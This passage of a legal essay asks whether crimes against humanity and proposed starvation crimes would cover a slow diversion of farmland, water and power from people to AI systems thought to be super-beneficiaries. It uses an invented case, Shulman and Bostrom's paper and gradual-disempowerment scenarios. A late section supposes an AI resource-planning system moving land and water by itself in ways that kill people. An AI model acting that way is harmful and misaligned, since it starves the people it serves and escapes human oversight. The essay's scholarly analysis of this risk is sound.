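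By Raman's count, 62 states and other entities submitted 64 documents. Five of these proposed adding forced marriage, but her survey lists only Mexico and Palestine as proposing starvation. This is thin support, though about two-thirds of UN members submitted nothing. We can also infer little about opposition from the documents, because the UN published them only in June, after the deadline, so governments weren't responding to the joint text. Palestine's sponsorship may lead some governments to treat the proposal as a judgment on Gaza, whatever they think of the wording.

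Raman expects most of the new crimes to stay in the compiled text and forced marriage to reach the final treaty, but she makes no separate prediction for starvation. She thinks the list of new crimes is long because governments give up little by adding them. No court is attached, so each addition mostly gives a state's own prosecutors more power, while a monitoring committee would make the state answer to outsiders.

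This probably understates the consequences of a starvation clause for a government that uses hunger against its own people. Its officials might be safe at home, but other member states would have to prosecute or extradite them if they travelled. The draft also obliges states to prevent crimes against humanity, so listing starvation as one would give them a duty to act on famine warnings. States disagree about that duty. The Argentine law professor Pezzano reports that Nigeria wants to delete the paragraph that contains it, while Colombia wants to add a standard of due diligence.

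The committee's recommendations on procedure in April 2027 could affect the starvation clause's chances as much as its wording does. If the conference can vote when consensus fails, Mexico and Palestine will need to persuade enough governments to win the vote. If it can't, a few determined opponents could keep starvation off the list of crimes.

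## Would these crimes cover a slow transfer of resources from humans to AI systems?

In the famines that shaped these crimes and proposals, people went hungry because of other people's wars and plans. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that some future AI systems, which could compete with humans for resources, may be super-beneficiaries, beings that get far more welfare from each unit of resources than a human can.

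"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists nine ways that digital minds could get more well-being than humans from the same resources. Running a computer may be cheaper than feeding and housing a person. Software can run faster than a brain, so a digital mind might experience many subjective years in one calendar year. Engineers might also design minds without the boredom that dulls human pleasures. In one illustration, the energy that sustains a person for a month would sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

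*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper conflates two claims. One is that a single AI system might gain more from a kilowatt-hour than any person could. The other is that each system might gain no more than a person would, but software is easy to copy, and the combined gain of a billion copies might outweigh everyone else's. A government that believes only the second claim can limit copying without taking food from people.

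Shulman and Bostrom write that, on a simple utilitarian view, people ought to hand over everything to super-beneficiaries once these exist, and let humanity perish if it is no longer useful. They don't recommend this, and they note that many ethical theories forbid taking other people's property to give it to whoever would gain most. But ordinary egalitarian rules could also endanger humans. If a state paid the same basic income to every person and every digital mind, and the digital minds multiplied, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive while still being enough for a digital mind.

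Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise. If super-beneficiaries had 99.99% of all resources and humans had 0.01%, the outcome would be about 99.99% as good as if super-beneficiaries had everything. Humans could still be very well off, because digital minds might make the world many orders of magnitude richer. A government can therefore accept the whole claim about AI welfare without wanting anyone to go hungry. But the growth has to come first. In an economy 10,000 times larger than today's, 0.01% is as much as people have now, whereas 0.01% of a 2,500-kilocalorie diet in today's economy is a quarter of a kilocalorie.

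Researchers disagree about whether any AI system has, or could have, experiences that are good or bad for it. Even those who think this is possible have not agreed on how to compare a machine's welfare with a person's.

Criminal judges could mostly avoid both questions. A government's belief that AI systems benefit from the transfer, true or not, is a motive, and motive rarely matters to these crimes.

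### The slow-diversion case

In this invented case, a country of 5 million people is at peace. Its government becomes convinced that the AI systems in its data centres are super-beneficiaries, and every year it moves some farmland, irrigation water and electricity from people to them. It could import more food but prefers to buy computers. The ministers do not want to harm anyone. Their health advisers warn of a serious risk that more people will die, but the ministers think fairer distribution will probably prevent these deaths.

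It doesn't. Food supply falls by 50 kilocalories (kcal) per person a day each year, roughly half a banana, and deaths above the normal level rise evenly:

| Year | Food supply per person a day | Excess deaths per 1,000 people | Excess deaths that year | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2,500 kcal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2,450 kcal | 0.1 | 500 | 500 |
| 4 | 2,300 kcal | 0.4 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
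| 8 | 2,100 kcal | 0.8 | 4,000 | 18,000 |
| 10 | 2,000 kcal | 1.0 | 5,000 | 27,500 |

If 8 people in every 1,000 normally die each year, the policy raises the death rate to 9 per 1,000 by the tenth year, or about 0.25 deaths per 10,000 people a day. The IPC's famine threshold is 2 deaths per 10,000 people a day, which in this country would mean 1,000 deaths a day. In the tenth year, about 123 people die each day, 14 of them because of the policy. The policy kills 27,500 people, but the death rate never comes close to the famine threshold.

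The table applies each crime to these facts. The last three rows are proposals, not existing law.

| Crime | Main obstacle | Would it cover the ministers? |
|---|---|---|
| Starvation as a method of warfare | There is no armed conflict | No |
| Extermination | There is probably no attack on civilians, and the ministers only run a risk of deaths | No |
| Genocide by conditions of life | Nobody intends to destroy a protected group | No |
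| Persecution | The government doesn't single anyone out for their identity | No |
| Murder | There is probably no attack, and the ministers aren't virtually certain of deaths | No |
| Torture | The victims aren't in anyone's custody or control | No |
| Other inhumane acts | There is probably no attack, and the ministers aren't virtually certain of great suffering | No |
| Starvation, as ABILA defines it | There is probably no attack, and perhaps no acute malnutrition | Probably not |
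| Starvation, as Mexico and the State of Palestine define it | There is probably no attack | Probably not |
| Marcus's second-degree famine crime | The ministers must have ignored evidence of starvation | Yes, in the later years |

Persecution must be based on a listed ground, such as politics, race or religion, or on another ground that international law universally recognises as impermissible. A prosecutor might try to save the charge by arguing that the government discriminates against humans for being human, but preferring machines to people is not yet a recognised ground.

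Without a war, prosecutors can't use the starvation war crime, which would be especially useful here because it doesn't require proof of harm. Dannenbaum notes in the World Peace Foundation's *Tom Dannenbaum on international criminal law and starvation* that causation gets harder to prove as more time passes between an act and its effects. In this scenario, the gap is up to ten years.

### Is the government attacking its people?

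A crime against humanity has to be part of an attack directed against a civilian population. The ministers could argue that their policy is not such an attack because hunger does nothing to advance it. The government wants land, water and power for data centres, which would run just as well if everyone lived on imported food. This makes the hunger look more like a side effect, such as a new motorway ruining local grain merchants, than like the intended result of a blockade.

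The weak point is that the government could have imported food but thought the money would do more good if spent on computers. A strict utilitarian government could make the same argument against every other remedy, since vegetable plots use water that could cool a data centre and a lorry of foreign flour uses fuel. If the government applied this reasoning consistently, it would have to stop people from feeding themselves, because any food they obtained would use resources that the machines could have used better. People could then avoid starving only by defeating the plan, and judges would have good reason to call the government's conduct an attack.

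The more literally a government acts on the simple utilitarian argument, the stronger the case that it is attacking its population. A government that adopts the 99.99% compromise would come nowhere close to such an attack. In the slow-diversion case, which falls between these two, the government takes resources that people need but doesn't stop them from looking for food, so a court would probably find no attack.

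Another difficulty is that, at the ICC, an attack must consist of acts listed in article 7, such as murder. As long as the ministers are only taking a risk, the deaths are probably not murder or extermination, so there may be no listed acts to constitute an attack.

### Conditions that kill one person in a thousand

Extermination by conditions of life requires conditions "calculated" to destroy part of a population. If "calculated" means intended, the ministers are innocent, because they don't aim to destroy anyone. If it means likely to have that effect, the answer depends on which group's conditions the judges examine. The policy kills 0.55% of the country over ten years, and most residents lose weight but survive. But hunger falls mainly on the poor. If all the deaths occurred among the poorest tenth, about one in 18 of those 500,000 people would die. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal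 once measured deaths against the population of a single village, so a prosecutor could reasonably ask the court to look at the poorest tenth.

The ministers' own reasoning makes it hard for them to plead ignorance. They claim that total welfare will rise, but they have no basis for that claim unless they have estimated what people would lose, including lives. An estimate that thousands will die is evidence of knowledge. However, suppose they honestly estimated, say, a 30% chance of mass deaths. A utilitarian could weight the deaths by that probability and still favour the transfer, but the estimate would help to acquit the ministers because article 30 requires virtual certainty.

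There are enough deaths for extermination, since tribunals have accepted as few as 16. Prosecutors should also be able to count the deaths together over ten years if one policy caused them all, though the defence would argue that they came from ten separate budgets. Dividing the deaths among defendants would be harder. A minister who started the policy and left after two years was in office for 1,500 of the deaths, while one who served only in the last two years was in office for 9,500.

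Proving that the policy caused any single death would be harder still. In the tenth year 45,000 people die, but 40,000 of them would have died anyway, so the chance that the policy caused any given death is one in nine. The extermination charges over starvation in Cambodia failed partly because too few deaths were proven. Prosecutors would need medical records that show malnutrition, and a government that cared little about the deaths may not have kept good records.

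### Would it help the ministers if AI systems were persons?

Ministers who argued that they had chosen the lesser evil would have to rely on article 31(1)(d), which covers duress and necessity. It requires a threat of death or serious bodily harm to the accused or "another person". The Statute doesn't define "person", but judges would almost certainly take it to mean a human being. An AI system also has no body, in the ordinary sense, that could suffer bodily harm.

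The ministers could cite a principle that Shulman and Bostrom discuss, under which two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. But that is an ethical claim, and the judges would be interpreting a treaty from 1998.

Even if the judges accepted that argument, the duress defence would probably fail, because a super-beneficiary that misses out on extra happiness doesn't face death. The ministers would have a stronger case if they pointed to systems that are already running and will be switched off without more power. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds which could live long but face early deletion might have an especially strong claim to resources. But duress also requires that the threat come from other people or from circumstances beyond the accused's control, and this government built the data centres.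 The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whom they cite, has argued that such overriding claims are a reason not to create "posthumans". A prosecutor could argue that they were also a reason not to build the data centres.

Under the draft convention, "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever", such as war, political instability or a public emergency, can justify a crime against humanity. The State of Palestine keeps the quoted phrase in its submission. If war can't justify starving people, somebody else's greater happiness probably can't either.

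### The two drafts and Marcus's reckless official

The definition by Mexico and the State of Palestine fits the ministers' conduct best because it covers farmland and irrigation works whatever the motive, including the welfare of machines.

The word "indispensable" is hard to apply here. When the country has 2,500 kcal per person a day, it can spare a few fields, and no single field is indispensable. Aid agencies commonly plan emergency rations of 2,100 kcal a day. If judges used that figure as the minimum for the average diet, supply would fall below it only in the ninth year, after 18,000 people had died. They would do better to ask how much food the poorest households could still get.

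ABILA's definition covers the systems that produce food, including farmland and irrigation. But the ministers aren't trying to deny anyone sustenance, and the alternative test refers only to acute malnutrition. Children who get slightly too little food for years are more likely to be stunted, meaning too short for their age. ABILA's explanatory note mentions stunting and impaired cognitive development among the harms of starvation, so a slow enough policy could do much of the damage it describes without meeting the test. Deleting "acute" would fix this but would also make the crime much broader.

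Under either draft, a prosecutor would no longer need to prove murder to show an attack, but the attack would still have to be directed against the population.

Marcus's second-degree crime has no such requirement, and the only question is when the ministers began to ignore evidence of starvation. The advisers' warning before the policy began was evidence of a risk, not of starvation, so the ministers are probably innocent at first. By the fourth year the death rate has risen from 8.0 to 8.4 per 1,000, which they could still blame on a bad winter for influenza, but by the eighth year they could no longer do so. Marcus's proposal is the only one in the table that clearly covers the case, but it has had little influence on the law. According to a footnote in World Peace Foundation's *Social theory of genocidal starvation* (2025), scholars of comparative politics took it up more than lawyers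 did.

### If the ministers know, or the country is at war

Suppose the statistics office reports at the end of the fourth year that the policy has killed 5,000 people and that the number will keep rising. The ministers read the report and continue the policy. They now have oblique intent for the remaining 22,500 deaths, which is enough for murder and, on the better reading, for extermination.

The ministers' guilt then depends entirely on whether there is an attack. The prosecution has a somewhat better case than against a ministry that only keeps some clinics closed, because this government takes more land every year from people it knows to be dying. But the ministers could still argue that they aren't targeting these people, and they would probably win because article 22 requires definitions of crimes to be interpreted strictly.

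A war would not by itself make the diversion a war crime. If the army is fighting on a distant border, the diversion has no connection with the fighting. Even if the data centres direct the army's drones, the government is supplying its war effort and isn't using hunger as a weapon. The war crime would apply if the government took water from a rebel-held valley to weaken the rebels. The ministers' theory about AI welfare would then be a pretext or, at most, a second motive. If the conflict were a civil war, the ICC could normally prosecute only if the state had also accepted the 2019 amendment.

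### If one ethnic group bears the loss

By the tenth year the country has lost 2.5 billion kcal of food a day, enough to feed a million people a normal diet. If a minority of a million bore the whole loss, its members would have nothing left to eat. Spreading the loss over everyone keeps the death rate low.

Suppose instead that the minority makes up half the country. Its members end up with 1,500 kcal each, and everyone else still has 2,500. If the government chose them because of their ethnicity, this is probably persecution. The discrimination is also good evidence that they are the target of an attack, which solves the prosecution's main problem. Presumably many more than 27,500 people would die, and ministers would almost certainly notice.

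Persecution is harder to prove if the government chose a group because the best rivers run through its land. Judges could check whether the government spared equally good rivers elsewhere. A finding of genocide would remain unlikely whether the government chose the group for its identity or its rivers, because a wish to supply the data centres is a reasonable explanation other than intent to destroy the group.

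### If a company buys the land

Such a transfer could happen without any government's involvement. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz consider a scenario in which AI systems act for themselves and humans cannot own them. People would do well at first, because the machines would be productive and would mostly use things, such as silicon, that people don't need. Later the machines would multiply and compete for scarce land and energy, until prices rose beyond what most humans could pay.

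A company that buys land and power for its AI systems could have the same effect today on a smaller scale, even if every farmer sells willingly and at a good price. The people who go hungry would mostly be those who had no land to sell and can no longer afford bread, much like the famine victims Amartya Sen described.

A slow transfer of resources from humans to AI systems would be very hard to call a crime. A company that buys land at the market price is acting lawfully, and it isn't acting against the people who buy bread. The ICC can only try human beings, so a prosecutor would have to charge the company's directors. The result would be different if the directors bought up a city's grain to force its residents out.

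Extermination requires killing, but a slow transfer of resources might not cause any deaths. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that humanity could decline without anyone starving, because people who can't afford space and education for children may have fewer of them. The State of Palestine would add "measures to prevent births" to the definition of extermination, but high housing prices would be hard to describe as such a measure.

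### If nobody intends it, or an AI system decides

The hardest variation for criminal law is one with no policy at all. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) collects several warnings of this kind. In one, by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, companies automate to act faster and prefer to deal with other automated companies. Eventually their industries can sustain an economy that doesn't need people, and humanity dies out.

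*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a fair reason to doubt them as forecasts, but the scenario is still clear enough to test the law. If a thousand firms contributed equally to the loss of 500 kcal, each took half a kilocalorie from the average person's daily diet. No director knew that his own purchases would kill anyone, and on their own they may well not have. The government failed to act, but a court can't infer a policy of attack from inaction alone. On Marcus's scale, this is incompetence or indifference, neither of which he would punish.

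Suppose ministers tell an AI system that runs the country's resource planning to maximise total welfare, and it moves the land and water by itself. The system can't be a defendant at the ICC. The rules on superiors wouldn't help much either, because they make a minister responsible for crimes that subordinates commit, and a machine can't commit a crime.

Prosecutors would have to treat the system as a tool and ask what the ministers did and knew. A minister who reads that people are dying and leaves the system running is in much the same legal position as an official who keeps a water main closed. A minister who never receives reports, because the system handles those too, is much safer from prosecution. This could tempt officials to delegate the decisions they might otherwise go to prison for. National legislators could remove the temptation by requiring a named official to approve any decision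 that reduces people's access to food or water.

### Should criminal law cover the slow-diversion case?

The case for closing the gap is simplest where ministers know that people are dying. They have knowingly caused 22,500 deaths and escape liability only because they weren't targeting the people who died, a distinction that matters little to the victims. ABILA points out that starvation falls hardest on children, elderly people and people with disabilities, who are least able to compete for food, and the same would be true here. Kearney argues that prosecuting leaders would provide accountability that human rights law does not. Officials who decide by calculation may also be unusually easy to deter, since they can take the risk of prison into account.

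The government would give up very little by obeying such a law, even by its own standards. If AI systems are as efficient as it believes, and growth is as fast as Shulman and Bostrom think possible, the food that would keep everyone alive is a tiny share of what the machines will eventually have. The ministers don't face a tragic choice, because they are starving people for a very small gain.

The opposing argument is that legislators would have to drop or greatly weaken the requirement of an attack before these ministers could be convicted. The law might then expose a health minister to prosecution for funding vaccines instead of heart surgery. Prosecutors have also had little success with much more obvious cases. World Peace Foundation's *Can we prosecute starvation* (2018) found few prosecutions that rested squarely on starvation, and named the many overlapping causes of famine among the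 main difficulties. It would be even harder to prove a case against a policy that raises the death rate by a few percent.

Criminal law would also apply late, because the ministers can't be guilty of knowingly killing people until there is evidence that people are dying, and by then 5,000 are dead. Other measures could work from the first year. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest limiting people's ability to sell their land to AI systems and giving everyone either permanent rights to use a certain amount of energy or an income that rises with prices. The UN committee that oversees the 1966 covenant on economic and social rights already expects governments to justify deliberate backward steps by reference to the rights in the covenant, which do not include the welfare of machines.

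Outside monitoring would help too, but governments seem less keen on it than on new crimes. Raman found only two actual designs for a monitoring body among the amendments to the crimes against humanity convention. The Nordic countries proposed a committee of eighteen experts that states would report to every four years. In the slow-diversion case, each report would show the average diet had shrunk by another 200 kcal. Raman doubts either design will survive in its present form.

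The opposing case is stronger for the company and the thousand firms, where it would not be fair to imprison anyone, than for ministers who know that people are dying and could feed them. A narrow crime could cover those ministers if prosecutors had to prove that they knew their policy was killing people, that they had the food or money to prevent it, and that using it would not have caused other people to die. The health minister would not be guilty, because her money is already saving other patients.

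Some people will call the last condition prejudiced because it puts human lives ahead of machine welfare. Shulman and Bostrom themselves ask whether favouring humans over digital minds with equal moral status would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. But a law can guarantee people enough to eat without ranking anyone's welfare above anyone else's. It can leave open how to divide the rest of the world's resources, which could be 99.99% of the total on Shulman and Bostrom's figures.
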